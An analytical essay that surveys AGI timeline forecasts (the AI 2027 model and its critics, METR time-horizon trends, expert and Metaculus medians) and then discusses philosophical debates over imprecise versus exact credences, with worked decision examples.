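In 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and soon far surpass people. Daniel Kokotajlo led the work, and the contributors included Eli Lifland, whose estimates of AI risk appear above. With the scenario, the project published a model of when "superhuman coders" would arrive, meaning AI systems that program better and much faster than a leading company's best programmers. The model extended METR's trend and adjusted it for other factors, including the help AI would give to research.

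A pseudonymous critic, titotal, examined the model's code and objected to its basic structure as well as its inputs. Titotal argued that very little data supported the model, that the superexponential curve was an arbitrary choice, and that the write-up misrepresented parts of the code. A widely shared graph did not show a typical run of the model. The forecasters had also fitted a curve to scores on one benchmark, RE-Bench, and then replaced its result with their own judgement of when AI would master the test.

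Kokotajlo and Lifland accepted several of these points. They agreed to correct the graph, dropped one of their arguments for superexponential growth and paid titotal $500. They defended using judgement, because a model restricted to factors with good data would leave out some very important ones. They also expected doublings to get easier, because going from tasks of 100 years to tasks of 1,000 years probably requires less new skill than going from one day to ten. Updated versions of the model had medians of 2029 and 2030, but still gave a 25–40% chance of superhuman coders by the end of 2027.

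The original model gave superexponential growth a 45% probability, before accounting for any help from AI in research. If, for example, superhuman coders had a 60% chance of arriving by the end of 2027 under superexponential growth and a 10% chance otherwise, a 45% weight would give an overall chance of 33%, and a 20% weight would give 20%. METR's series has only a dozen or so data points, too few to determine which weight is right.

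Kokotajlo and Lifland called their model the "least bad" one available and asked critics to do better. Titotal advised preferring plans that hold up under extreme uncertainty. A commenter on the exchange took this to mean using a wide collection of models, including some in which progress stalls, and giving *AI 2027*'s very little weight. Another commenter said that a formal model can be worse than none, citing the economist Paul Samuelson's predictions that the Soviet economy would overtake the American one. Lifland agreed that plans should be robust, but replied that nobody can choose one without at least a vague idea of how likely different outcomes are.

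Titotal's criticism weakens the model's numbers more than it weakens the claim that superhuman coders might arrive by 2027. That claim requires only a modest probability, which many different models could produce. Whether the probability was 25% or 40% depended on assumptions that nobody could test.

### From test tasks to real work

METR's original tasks are self-contained, with instructions a newcomer could follow and results a computer can score. METR says most jobs aren't like this. They require knowing about earlier decisions and dealing with other people, and a computer often can't score the results. AI systems did substantially worse when METR judged their work as a whole instead of with automatic tests.

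The November update tested some less clearly defined skills. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and that METR's staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

OpenAI and Google have published AI models' success rates on their own staff's tasks. Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses these data to estimate an 80% time horizon of about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment in the models' favour, and about 9 minutes at Google. Extrapolations from benchmarks give horizons 33 and 41 times as long, respectively.

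Part of the gap arises because METR measures how long a task takes a capable person new to the project, while an expert who knows the project may work up to ten times faster. Adjusting for a tenfold difference still leaves a gap of three or four times. People also choose which work to give to an AI system, and their choices can change as the systems improve, so the company figures don't cover a fixed set of tasks as METR's do.

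If the gap stayed at a factor of 33, real work would lag behind the benchmark by five doublings, or 20 months at a four-month doubling time, which would delay a forecast but otherwise change it little. But Naam finds that OpenAI's real-work horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's trend predict. If real-work horizons double every year while benchmark horizons double every four months, the lag keeps growing, and the benchmark trend can't be used to forecast a date for real work.

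### What would count as AGI

In its charter, OpenAI describes AGI as highly autonomous systems that do most economically valuable work better than people. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said people may look back on GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, as the model that marked AGI's arrival. OpenAI has not formally claimed this. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar game-like puzzles, Astra scored 62.7% under the standard test, which does not let it keep its reasoning from one move to the next, and 99.9% when it could. ARC Prize, which runs the test, says the result does not prove AGI, because the puzzles are closed worlds with fixed rules.

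People who agree about everything AI systems can do may still disagree about whether AGI exists. The philosopher Toby Ord compares AGI to a cloud around a mountain. Hikers can sensibly plan to climb through it, but once they are in the mist, they can't say exactly when they entered.

Ord prefers to forecast "transformative AI", which he describes as AI that could take over the world if its goals conflicted with ours, and that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress. A reader objected that people would argue for years about whether AI had reached that point. Ord replied that a sharper definition can measure the wrong thing. If the threshold is that AI can do 99% of remote jobs, the date depends on how hard the last few jobs are to automate, and some of those may need a human only for legal reasons.

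### Whether anyone can pin down a median

Many forecasters summarize their views with a median, the year by which they think AGI is as likely as not to have arrived. Anthony DiGiovanni, who writes about decisions under deep uncertainty, questioned in an exchange with Lifland whether anyone can justify such an exact year. AGI would be unprecedented, forecasters get little feedback on their intuitions about it, and well-informed people continue to disagree.

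DiGiovanni doubts a forecaster's claim that her median date for the arrival of AGI is 2031 rather than 2034, even if she admits she is very unsure when it will arrive. Suppose she is building a model and must choose between 40 and 50 for some quantity. If she has no reason to favour either, or has reasons on both sides that she can't weigh, he thinks she should keep both numbers and everything in between.

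He does accept some comparisons, such as between median forecasts of 2030 and 2060. He thinks AI is moving too fast for 2060 to be reasonable, but he trusts that intuition only because it draws on a lot of reading about AI forecasts and on cautious projections of progress.

Lifland agreed that nobody can estimate the inputs with high precision, but he considered the models valuable because they offer a framework for thinking about the question and show the forecasters' reasoning. DiGiovanni answered that if their beliefs are imprecise, a range of forecasts would show this better than a single distribution. Another participant pointed out that forecasters have predicted increasingly unprecedented events reasonably well. DiGiovanni thought this record supports some precision in some fields, but considered it an open question how far it extends to AGI.

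A rough calculation supports DiGiovanni's distinction between large and small differences. If AGI required an 80% time horizon of 2,000 hours on real work, reaching it from OpenAI's 16 minutes would take almost 13 doublings. That means one doubling every 3.7 months to get there in four years, every 5.6 months to get there in six, or every 2.6 years to get there in 34. Doubling times of several years are hard to reconcile with METR's measurements. But 3.7 and 5.6 months are both well within the range measured across different periods and tasks, so the evidence doesn't favour a median of 2030 over one of 2032.

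Violet Hour, another pseudonymous writer, asks why skill at short-range forecasting should carry over to AGI. We expect rain to make pavements wet partly because we have often seen it happen and partly because we know how it happens. With wars and elections, the pressures that moved earlier leaders are likely to recur, so a forecaster's good record on such questions is evidence of how well they will forecast the next one. Violet Hour regards extending this reasoning to AGI as "a hope" without a similar account of what makes good forecasters good and why it should work for AGI.

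Violet Hour wants forecasters to spend less time on probabilities and more on describing how AI development would unfold. Two people who seem to disagree about a date may instead disagree about which possibilities to consider. One critic replied that a planner always has some distribution over outcomes, stated or not. That is a fair point about decisions, but it doesn't explain how AI would develop. The tournament evidence on precision came from questions that mostly closed within months, so Violet Hour's doubt applies especially to the finer digits of an AGI forecast.

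Ord recommends "broad timelines", a probability distribution spread over many years, because experts disagree and anyone with a narrow range must assume that equally well-informed people are wrong. His own median for transformative AI is 2038, with an 80% interval from 3 to 100 years ahead. He adds that forecasters with a reputation for early dates often have broad distributions too. Kokotajlo's most likely year for AI as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks is 2028, but he gives only a 27% chance that AI that good will arrive by then. His median is 2030, and his 80% interval runs from 2027 to some time after 2050.

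Ord's argument is about how uncertain the date is, which is a separate question from DiGiovanni's about how tightly the evidence fixes the probabilities. Even a very broad distribution can contain exact probabilities. Ord reads Kokotajlo's distribution as giving a 28% chance that such AI arrives during the current US presidential term, 35% during the next term, 13% during the one after and 24% later. Expert disagreement is a good reason to spread probability over several terms, but it doesn't show that the current term should get 28% rather than 20%.

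### Comparing published forecasts

In April and May 2026, FRI, which ran the persuasion tournament, surveyed a panel of experts. The experts' median estimate was an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. AGI here means AI that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The table compares their forecast dates with others from 2026, including two from Metaculus.

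| Forecaster | Event | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, July | "Weakly general AI" | August 2028 |
| Kokotajlo | AI as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 2030 |
| Metaculus, July | "First general AI system" | October 2032 |
| Ord | Transformative AI | 2038 |
| FRI's superforecasters | AGI, if it arrives before 2100 | 2047 |
| FRI's experts | AGI, if it arrives before 2100 | 2050 |

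These dates come from different questions. Metaculus's two medians are four years apart, although many of the same people may have answered both questions, so the definition of AGI alone can move a date by years. FRI's dates are also conditional on AGI arriving this century. If the panel gives AGI an 80% chance of arriving before 2100, and half of that chance falls before 2050, its probability of AGI by 2050 is about 40%, so its unconditional median is later than 2050.

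Kokotajlo's definition is fairly close to FRI's. It requires the level of top experts rather than the 90th percentile, but only on "virtually all" tasks rather than in every occupation. He puts the probability of meeting his definition by 2050 at a little under 90%, while the panel puts the probability of meeting FRI's at 40%. The difference in wording is unlikely to explain so large a gap.

Waiting to see whether AGI arrives would separate these two forecasts slowly. If it arrives by 2050, the likelihood ratio in Kokotajlo's favour will be at most 0.9/0.4, or about 2.3. If it hasn't arrived by then, the ratio in the panel's favour will be less than 0.6/0.1, or 6. Neither ratio reaches 20, even after more than two decades. Evidence that separates the forecasts sooner has to come from intermediate results.

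### What recent results have separated

Results so far count most clearly against forecasts of slow progress on benchmarks. METR estimated the time horizon of GPT-5, released in August 2025, at 214 minutes. At the old rate of one doubling every seven months, the best model seven months later should have had a horizon of about 7 hours. At the rate since 2024, it should have had one of about 19 hours. Mythos Preview's horizon was at least 16 hours. This comparison of two models is not conclusive, because the interval for GPT-5 ran from about 2 to 8 hours. But across all models since 2023, METR's interval for the doubling time excludes the old rate, while the interval based on its earlier set of tasks did not.

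According to ARC Prize, the best AI model scored about 0.5% on ARC-AGI-3 when the test came out in March 2026, and Astra scored 62.7% under the same standard rules six months later. Anyone who had expected the test to stay difficult for AI models for years was wrong. FRI says that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

A forecaster can accept all this and still expect AGI to arrive late, as long as she expects benchmark scores to improve faster than performance on real work. The results count against her only to the extent that she had also expected slow progress on benchmarks. Much of Naam's evidence would support the view of someone who had predicted fast progress on benchmarks and slow real-world gains.

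The evidence on *AI 2027*'s fast scenario is mixed. In August 2025, GPT-5's 80% time horizon was 25 minutes. A commenter on a post in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) called this strong evidence against *AI 2027*'s superexponential curve, which reached four hours by the end of that year. Another noted that scores on a popular coding test were also behind the scenario, at 75% against an expected 85%. But Mythos Preview had an 80% horizon of four hours early in 2026, only a few months later than the scenario expected. By November, Zvi described METR's estimate of a doubled rate of progress as several months ahead of the scenario. Naam pointed out that the scenario also had AI systems completing tasks of several months by then, far beyond anything in the company data.

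Regular measurements of real work could separate more of these views. Suppose one forecaster expects the horizon for OpenAI's own tasks to double every four months and another expects it to double once a year. After a year, the first would predict a horizon of about 2 hours and the second about half an hour. If each measurement is uncertain by a factor of two in either direction, about 14 months of data would tell their forecasts apart at a 5% error rate. This assumes that OpenAI keeps measuring the same kinds of task in the same way, but it has already changed its method once, in November 2026.

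## Whether beliefs should be as coarse as the evidence

Someone who has read two forecasts still has to form a belief before new measurements can separate them. Suppose a woman can't tell from her evidence whether the chance of a flood is 20% or 30%. At a 5% error rate, she would need about 200 independent observations to do so. Her evidence supports 24% or 27% just as well as 25%, which might seem to be a reason not to give the flood a credence of exactly 25%.

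The inference fails in at least one kind of case. Suppose somebody tosses a fair coin to choose between two slot machines, one that pays out on 20% of plays and one that pays out on 30%. Before anyone has played, no evidence shows which machine was chosen. Yet a credence of exactly 25% in a payout is right, because the coin toss means the two models should get equal weight. Nothing settles the weights in the flood case, so her 25% comes partly from her prior, and someone with the same evidence and a different prior would arrive at another number.

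Many philosophers think that in such cases she should have an imprecise credence, a belief state represented by a set of probability functions instead of one. Each function assigns an exact probability to every claim, and she updates each function by Bayes' rule. She is definitely more confident of one claim than of another only if every function gives the first a higher probability. If the functions give a flood probabilities from 20% to 30%, she is more confident of a flood than of rolling a six and less confident of it than of tossing heads. She has no settled view on whether a flood is more likely than drawing a spade from a full pack, which has a probability of 25%.

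### Matching belief to the evidence

The philosopher Scott Sturgeon holds that belief should match the character of the evidence. He writes that "evidential precision begets attitudinal precision; and evidential imprecision begets attitudinal imprecision" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities*, 2014).

The philosopher James Joyce argues that a single number leaves out part of the character of the evidence. The balance of the evidence is how far it favours a claim over its negation, and its weight is how much evidence there is. A hundred tosses, half of them heads, are as evenly balanced between heads and tails as no tosses at all, but only the hundred tosses have any weight. Evidence also varies in specificity. A report that a coin lands heads two-thirds of the time is more specific than a report that it lands heads at least two-thirds of the time.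 A credence of 50% in heads shows only the balance. Joyce would represent credence in heads by 50% for a well-tested fair coin and by the whole range from 0% to 100% for a wholly unknown coin.

The usual way to get an exact number from no evidence is the principle of indifference, which gives possibilities equal probability when nothing favours any of them over the others. Vallinder, in *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia*, shows that the principle gives conflicting answers for an urn of marbles whose colours are completely unknown. The probability of drawing a black marble is 1/2 if the possibilities are "black" and "not black", but 1/11 if they are the eleven basic colour words of English.

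Even where a 50% probability of heads looks natural, Joyce objects to the other probabilities that come with it. A uniform prior on a coin's bias makes every number of heads in 100 tosses, from 0 to 100, equally probable. The probability of fewer than 17 heads is then 17/101, or 16.8%, slightly more than the 16.7% chance of rolling a one with a fair die. In a passage quoted in Carr's *Imprecise evidence without imprecise credences* (2019), Joyce asks whether anyone really knows enough about an unknown coin to be sure that they should bet $100 on fewer than 17 heads rather than on rolling a one.

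People's choices also suggest that they treat unknown probabilities differently from known ones. Suppose an urn contains 90 marbles, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are blue or yellow in an unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, but would also rather bet on "blue or yellow" than on "red or yellow". The first preference makes sense only if red is more probable than blue, and the second only if blue is more probable than red, so no exact credences can justify both, but a set of credences can. If the probability of blue ranges from 0 to 2/3 across the set, the lowest expected value of a 1-unit bet is 1/3 on red, 0 on blue, 2/3 on "blue or yellow" and 1/3 on "red or yellow". Someone who judges bets by their lowest expected value will therefore choose as these people do. Al-Najjar and Weinstein suggest another explanation, which is that people suspect that whoever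 offers the bet can manipulate the odds. Outside a laboratory, that suspicion is often sensible.

Averaging two models can also lose a property they share. Suppose one forecaster gives each of two distant valleys a 1/3 chance of flooding, another gives each a 2/3 chance, and both treat the floods as independent. The average of their forecasts gives each valley a 1/2 chance of flooding, but it gives a 5/18 chance that both flood, which is more than the 1/4 that independence requires. This is a good reason for a committee of forecasters not to publish only the average. It is less of a problem for one person who is unsure which forecaster to believe, because a flood in one valley is evidence for the more pessimistic forecaster and so should raise her probability of a flood in the other.

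### Digits that nothing supports

DiGiovanni doubts that anyone can justify a median AGI date of 2031 rather than 2034. Jesse Clifton raises a simpler version of this doubt in *You probably already like imprecise probabilities*, imagining a friend who puts the chance of rain tomorrow at 0.50496847. Most people would find this silly, because nothing the friend knows supports the later digits. The friend could offer the usual defences of exact credences, which are that dropping digits throws away information and that people without exact credences can lose money on a series of bets. Clifton argues that if these defences don't persuade us about the eighth digit, we already accept some imprecision and only have to decide how much.

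One reader compared exact credences to other Bayesian ideals that people should approximate but can't achieve, such as updating instantly on all the evidence. Another pointed out that 0.5 is just as exact as 0.50496847, since each is a single number. On this view, the long number is silly because it suggests that the friend's estimate would hardly change with more information.

The extra digits are also nearly useless. By the formula for comparing forecasters, showing that forecasts this far from 50% were better than forecasts of 50% would take about 162,000 independent days, or some 440 years. That is a good reason to leave the extra digits out of a conversation. But rounding to 0.5 doesn't answer Clifton, because the friend may have no more reason to say 0.5 than 0.48.

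Sometimes the evidence leaves even the first digit of a probability in doubt. Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, imagines a stranger who pulls a tube of toothpaste out of a bag, then a live jellyfish, then a travel-sized tube of toothpaste. It is hard to say whether to give toothpaste a 20%, 40% or 80% chance of coming out next. Elga nevertheless argues that a perfectly rational person would have an exact credence.

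### Refusing a certain gain

Elga's argument uses two bets on one event, such as a coin of unknown bias landing heads. Bet A loses 10 units on heads and wins 15 on tails. Bet B wins 15 on heads and loses 10 on tails. A woman knows that she will be offered A and then, before the toss, B. If she takes both, she gains 5 units however the coin lands.

If her credence in heads is exactly p, bet A has an expected value of 15 − 25p and bet B has one of 25p − 10. A is worth taking when p is below 0.6, and B when p is above 0.4, so she will always want at least one. If her credence covers everything from 0 to 1, the expected value of each bet runs from −10 to 15. Because A's expected value is positive for some probabilities in that range and negative for others, a permissive rule lets her refuse it. The same is true of B, so she may then refuse that too. If she refuses both, she gets nothing, although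 taking both would have given her 5 units for certain.

Elga claimed that no decision rule for imprecise credences could forbid refusing both bets, but he later acknowledged in an erratum that some can. One such rule, maximin, picks the option with the highest minimum expected value. That minimum is 5 for taking both bets, 0 for refusing both and −10 for taking only one, so maximin picks taking both. Chandler argues in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp* that Elga's principle for sequences of choices is too strong, and that at least one kind of imprecise model satisfies a slightly weaker version. Bradley and Steele (2014) argue in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?* that an imprecise agent can make reasonable sequences of decisions, and they defend rules that merely permit her to refuse both bets.

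The permissive position is hard to accept when she knows that both bets are coming. Every member of her committee agrees that taking both is better than refusing both, so she can't justify refusing both by appealing to disagreement among them. But this is an objection to deciding about each bet separately, and it doesn't show that her beliefs are at fault. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry compares her to someone who can't rank two goods. Such a person can also make a series of choices that leaves her worse off, yet few people conclude that all goods must be comparable.

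### The painted coin

Roger White's objection concerns learning. You have no idea whether a certain claim, X, is true, but a friend knows. She takes a fair coin and writes whichever is true, "X" or "not X", on the heads side and the other on the tails side. She paints over the coin so you can't see which side is heads, and tosses it. It lands with "X" facing up. How confident should you be that it landed heads?

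Let x be your credence in X. The coin can land with "X" up in two ways: heads with X true, with probability x/2, or tails with X false, with probability (1 − x)/2. These add up to 1/2 whatever x is, so once you see "X", your credence in heads should be (x/2)/(1/2) = x. If you see "not X" instead, it should be 1 − x.

| Credence in X | Credence in heads after seeing "X" | Credence in heads after seeing "not X" |
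|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 25% | 25% | 75% |
| 20% to 30% | 20% to 30% | 70% to 80% |
| 0 to 100% | 0 to 100% | 0 to 100% |

In the last two rows, an exact credence of 50% in heads spreads into a range when you look at the coin. Philosophers call this dilation. White thinks the result in the last row is absurd. If you know nothing about X, you seem to learn nothing about heads by seeing "X" on the coin. The result also seems to violate the reflection principle, which requires your current credence to be the average of the credences you expect to have later. You know before the toss that your credence in heads will soon range from 0 to 100%, so it seems that it should already have that range.

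Defenders of imprecise credences reply that every committee member obeys the reflection principle. A member who gives X 90% is equally likely to end up giving heads 90% or 10%, which average 50%. The committee's range is the same after either result only because its members change places, so that the member who gives heads 90% after seeing "X" would give it 10% after seeing "not X". Defenders also deny that the result is irrelevant to heads, except for a member who gives X exactly 50%. If you see "X" on the coin and later learn that X is true, you know for certain that the coin landed heads.

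This explains dilation, but dilation can still lead to odd decisions. Suppose a bet on heads wins 12 units or loses 10. Before you look at the coin, the bet has an expected value of 1. Afterwards, if you know nothing about X, its expected value runs from −10 to 12, and under maximin you should refuse it. You should therefore be willing to pay almost 1 unit not to see the coin. The statistician I. J. Good showed in 1967 that, for someone with exact credences, free evidence never lowers the expected value of a decision.

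### Accuracy

Schoenfield (2017), in *The Accuracy and Rationality of Imprecise Credences*, asks whether imprecise credences help people have accurate beliefs. In the paper's example, you know only that a coin's chance of heads is between 5% and 95%. On Joyce's view, your credence should cover that whole range. Schoenfield starts from the principle that rationality can't require a belief state if another is sure to be at least as accurate.

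Suppose we can score the accuracy of any belief state from 0 to 1, and your imprecise credence scores 0.75 if the coin lands heads. As an exact credence in heads rises from 0 to 1, its score if the coin lands heads rises continuously from 0 to 1, so some exact credence also scores 0.75. If these two states scored differently when the coin lands tails, accuracy could never justify holding the one with the lower score. Defenders of imprecise credences can't accept this, because they think that some evidence requires each of these states. They must therefore accept that the two states also score the same if the coin lands tails. The exact credence is then as accurate as the imprecise one however the coin lands, so accuracy can't require the imprecise one.

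A defender might say that one number can't measure the accuracy of an imprecise state. Schoenfield has an argument from symmetry for this case. A range of 5% to 95% for heads implies the same range for tails, so the state should be equally accurate whichever way the coin lands. The same is true of an exact 50%. If either state were more accurate than the other after heads, it would also be more accurate after tails, and nobody should ever hold the other. Therefore, neither state can be more accurate than the other.

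This is also a problem for the weaker claim that imprecise credences are permissible. If the wide range is never less accurate than 50%, accuracy can't require a credence of 50% even when you know the coin is fair. Schoenfield concludes that anyone who bases all rational requirements on accuracy and thinks credences should match known chances should reject imprecise credences in such cases.

Someone could accept these proofs and still say that rationality involves more than accuracy, such as not acting as if one had information one lacks. Joyce can't easily say this, because he thinks rules of evidence matter only as ways of achieving accuracy.

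### Sets that never narrow

Imprecise credences can also make learning impossible. Vallinder considers a person who knows nothing about a coin's bias and follows Joyce in admitting every credence that her evidence doesn't exclude. Her credence that the next toss will land heads covers everything between 0 and 1. She then sees 500 heads in 1,000 tosses. Each credence in the range moves towards 50%, but the range still covers everything between 0 and 1.

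The reason is that some members start with very strong opinions. Take a member whose prior is equivalent to having already seen 4,009 heads and 1 tail. After the 1,000 tosses, that member gives heads a credence of (4,009 + 500)/(4,010 + 1,000) = 90%. Every other number between 0 and 1 is also some member's credence, so the range is still 0 to 1. Philosophers call this belief inertia. Rinard (2013), in *Against Radical Credal Imprecision*, gives a starker example. Either all the marbles in an urn are green or a tenth of them are, so each green marble drawn is ten times as probable if they are all green. Yet someone whose credence that they are all green starts as a range from 0 to 1 still has that range after drawing four billion green marbles in a row.

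Joyce accepts this result, writing that "you cannot learn anything in cases of pronounced ignorance". Vallinder objects that such cases would be very common. If a person must start with every credence that a lack of evidence allows, almost all her beliefs start with the full range, and for many of them the range can never narrow.

Vallinder proves that excluding members with extreme starting credences isn't enough to solve the problem. Suppose every member has to start with a credence in heads between 10% and 90%. A prior equivalent to 3,100 imaginary heads and 400 imaginary tails starts at 89%, so it qualifies, and after the 1,000 tosses it still gives heads 80%. Vallinder suggests limiting the ratio of imaginary heads to imaginary tails instead, but a limit of 9 to 1 in either direction is the same restriction and admits the same prior. Limiting the total number of imaginary tosses does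 work, and the table shows how far the range then narrows from 0 to 100%.

| Most imaginary tosses allowed | Range after 500 heads in 1,000 tosses |
|---|---|
| 2 | 49.9% to 50.1% |
| 100 | 45.5% to 54.5% |
| 4,000 | 10% to 90% |

The 1,000 tosses can't show which limit is right, so someone has to choose it without evidence, and imprecise credences were meant to avoid such choices. The width of the range also doesn't match the evidential resolution of the tosses, which is about 5 percentage points at a 5% error rate. The width measures how much the admitted priors still differ in the probability they give heads on the next toss. With the strictest limit, they differ so little that the person's credence in heads is practically exact, although she still can't tell a 49% coin from a 51% coin.

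### Where the set ends

The problem of arbitrary digits also applies to the ends of a range. If nothing supports a credence of 25% over one of 24%, it is hard to see what supports a range of 20% to 30% over one of 20% to 30.001%. Carr considers the reply that rationality permits both ranges. But a defender of exact credences can say the same of 24% and 25%, so ranges have no advantage over exact credences on this problem.

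Using the widest possible range avoids the choice but conflicts with obvious comparisons. Rinard describes one urn that contains only green marbles and another whose colours are unknown. You should be more confident of drawing green from the first, so every committee member must give green from the second a credence below 100%, and the range can't reach 100%. If the first urn instead contains a million marbles, all green except one white, the upper end has to be below 999,999 in a million.

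People who use imprecise credences also need a rule for which probability functions to include in their set, the representor. *What determines membership of the representor in the UEV model?*, a question to DiGiovanni about his version of the approach, contrasts admitting every function that the evidence doesn't rule out with admitting only those that some consideration positively supports. The first rule makes it easier to include the stubborn functions that prevent learning, while the second needs a standard for how much support is enough.

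One could let membership come in degrees, so that a credence of 25% counts fully and one of 35% only slightly. Carr asks what those degrees would represent. A rational person already has opinions about which credences her evidence supports, and these can serve the same purpose. On Carr's view, unclear evidence makes it unclear which exact credence is rational. The woman can give the flood a credence of 25% while doubting that this is the credence her evidence supports. This also answers Joyce's question about the coin and the die. Someone with a uniform prior prefers to bet on the coin, but she can be unsure whether her evidence justifies that preference.

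Carr's view doesn't specify which number the woman should adopt, and isn't meant to, because Carr thinks the evidence leaves this unclear. But the woman still has to act on the number she has, and her doubts about it don't change the expected value of a bet on the flood.

Rinard would keep the ranges but treat them as weaker claims. A range of 20% to 30% would mean only that the woman's credence is definitely not outside it, and would leave open what is true inside. A range of 19% to 31% would then also be correct, only less specific, so nobody would need to find exactly where the range ends. Roberts (2013), in *Fuzzy Credence as Vague Credence*, also treats imprecise credence as a kind of vagueness, and argues that this avoids Elga's conclusion. Rinard's proposal works well for describing a belief to other people but is less useful for calculating what to do, because the answer may depend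 on what the range leaves open.

### A best estimate and its resilience

Gregory Lewis, whose objections to rounding appear above, recommends stating an exact best estimate along with its resilience. A forecaster who thinks a famine has a 12% chance should say 12%, not "about 10%" or "unlikely", and add that she expects five more hours of research to move her estimate by, for example, 6 points. For a quantity that somebody will measure, such as the area of a sea, she can give a standard error or an interval. Her readers then have a number to calculate with and know how much it might change.

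In *Complex cluelessness as credal fragility*, Lewis objects to imprecise credences because a single committee member can block a comparison. If 99 members think one charity does more good than another and one member disagrees, a unanimity rule gives no answer. Lewis thinks people nearly always have some idea of which members are more plausible, and that they do better to use it than ignore it.

Lewis's evidence comes from forecasting. In December 2017, after almost no research, he gave a 10% chance that another European Union country would schedule a referendum on leaving the EU or the euro before 2019. No country did. Someone whose range of probabilities went above 50% couldn't have said that an even-odds bet against a referendum was better than no bet. On questions like this, Lewis's average score was about 0.23 and the median forecaster's was about 0.32, on a version of the Brier score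 where lower is better and always saying 50% scores 0.5.

These results support making exact guesses on questions whose answers are known within about a year. Lewis extends the conclusion to charities' effects on the far future because he thinks the reasoning differs only in degree. Nobody has scored such long-range forecasts, so his extension is open to the same doubt as extending tournament results to AGI.

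A decision-maker can use resilience to decide whether to look for more evidence, but it doesn't make one 50% bet better than another. If she has to bet on heads now, a fair coin and a coin of unknown bias are worth the same to her. If she can watch one toss before choosing heads or tails, the unknown coin is better. With a uniform prior over its bias, she will guess the next toss correctly with probability 2/3, compared with 1/2 for the fair coin.

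Anyone who reports how resilient a probability is also needs to say what kind of new evidence they are assuming. The 4% chance that asteroid 2024 YR4 would hit the Moon was resilient to five more hours of work on the same data, but not to new telescope observations.

Lewis thinks resilience is mainly useful for deciding what to investigate. Someone about to donate to a malaria charity can predict that it will save children's lives, but she knows much less about how saving them will affect population growth and the distant future. She should research those effects further if they matter more than the immediate ones and a few more weeks of work would probably improve her guess about them. If no feasible research would improve it, she should act on the guess she has. The research is worth doing only if it could change her decision.

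### One decision

Suppose the woman can pay 1 unit for a barrier that would certainly prevent a loss of 10 units this year. If the probability of the loss is p, paying has an expected net gain of 10p − 1, so it is worthwhile when p is above 10%. Her evidence shows only that p is between 5% and 20%, so the expected net gain could be anywhere from −0.5 to +1.

With an exact credence, she acts on her best estimate. The calculation is then simple, but the answer depends on which estimate she chooses. The midpoint of the range is 12.5%, which gives a net gain of 0.25, so she pays. Averaging the two ends on a logarithmic scale, which is often sensible for small probabilities, gives exactly 10% and a net gain of zero. If she thinks the lower end is more plausible and settles on 8%, she doesn't pay.

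With an imprecise credence, she needs a further rule because her committee isn't unanimous. One such rule, E-admissibility, permits any option that has the highest expected value according to at least one member. It permits her either to pay or not to pay, because some members' probabilities are above 10% and others' are below.

Under maximin, she should pay, because paying costs 1 unit for certain, while not paying has an expected loss of up to 2 units. She has to apply the rule to the total expected loss of each option. If she applied it to the net gain from paying, she would compare a minimum of −0.5 with 0 for not paying, and decide not to pay.

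Elga's problem can also appear here. Suppose she refuses to pay 1 unit today, and tomorrow the seller offers the same barrier for 1.5 units. E-admissibility permits the refusal, which is best if p is below 10%, and then permits the purchase, which is best if p is above 15%. No single probability supports both choices, and together they cost her half a unit more than buying the barrier today. Carr mentions a rule called Caprice that takes past actions into account, and such a rule could forbid the purchase after the refusal. But two people with the same beliefs and options may then have to act differently because of what they did yesterday.

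On Lewis's approach, she starts with a best estimate of 12.5% and asks whether better evidence is worth its cost. Suppose she thinks the true probability is equally likely to be 5% or 20%. If she pays for the barrier now, she expects to gain 0.25 units. If she could first learn the true probability from a study, she would pay at 20%, gaining 1, and not pay at 5%, gaining nothing. Her expected gain would then be 0.5, so the study is worth up to 0.25 units to her. If it costs more than that, or would come too late, she should pay for the barrier now.

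A less reliable study is worth less. One that gives the right answer 80% of the time is worth 0.1 units, and one that is right two-thirds of the time or less is worth nothing, because she would pay regardless of what it found. A short record is worth nothing for the same reason. Four similar years without a loss would lower her estimate to about 10.02%, and she would still pay, though a fifth such year would change her mind.

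Now suppose her evidence puts p between 15% and 20%. The net gain from paying is then between +0.5 and +1, and the disagreement disappears.

| Approach | p between 5% and 20% | p between 15% and 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Exact credence | Pay if the best estimate is above 10% | Pay |
| Imprecise credence with E-admissibility | Either choice is permissible | Pay |
| Imprecise credence with maximin | Pay | Pay |
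| Best estimate with resilience | Pay now or get more evidence, depending on its cost | Pay |

She needs about 46 independent observations to tell 5% from 20% at a 5% error rate, and about 620 to tell 15% from 20%. She has no reason to tell 15% from 20%, because both are above the 10% at which paying becomes worthwhile.
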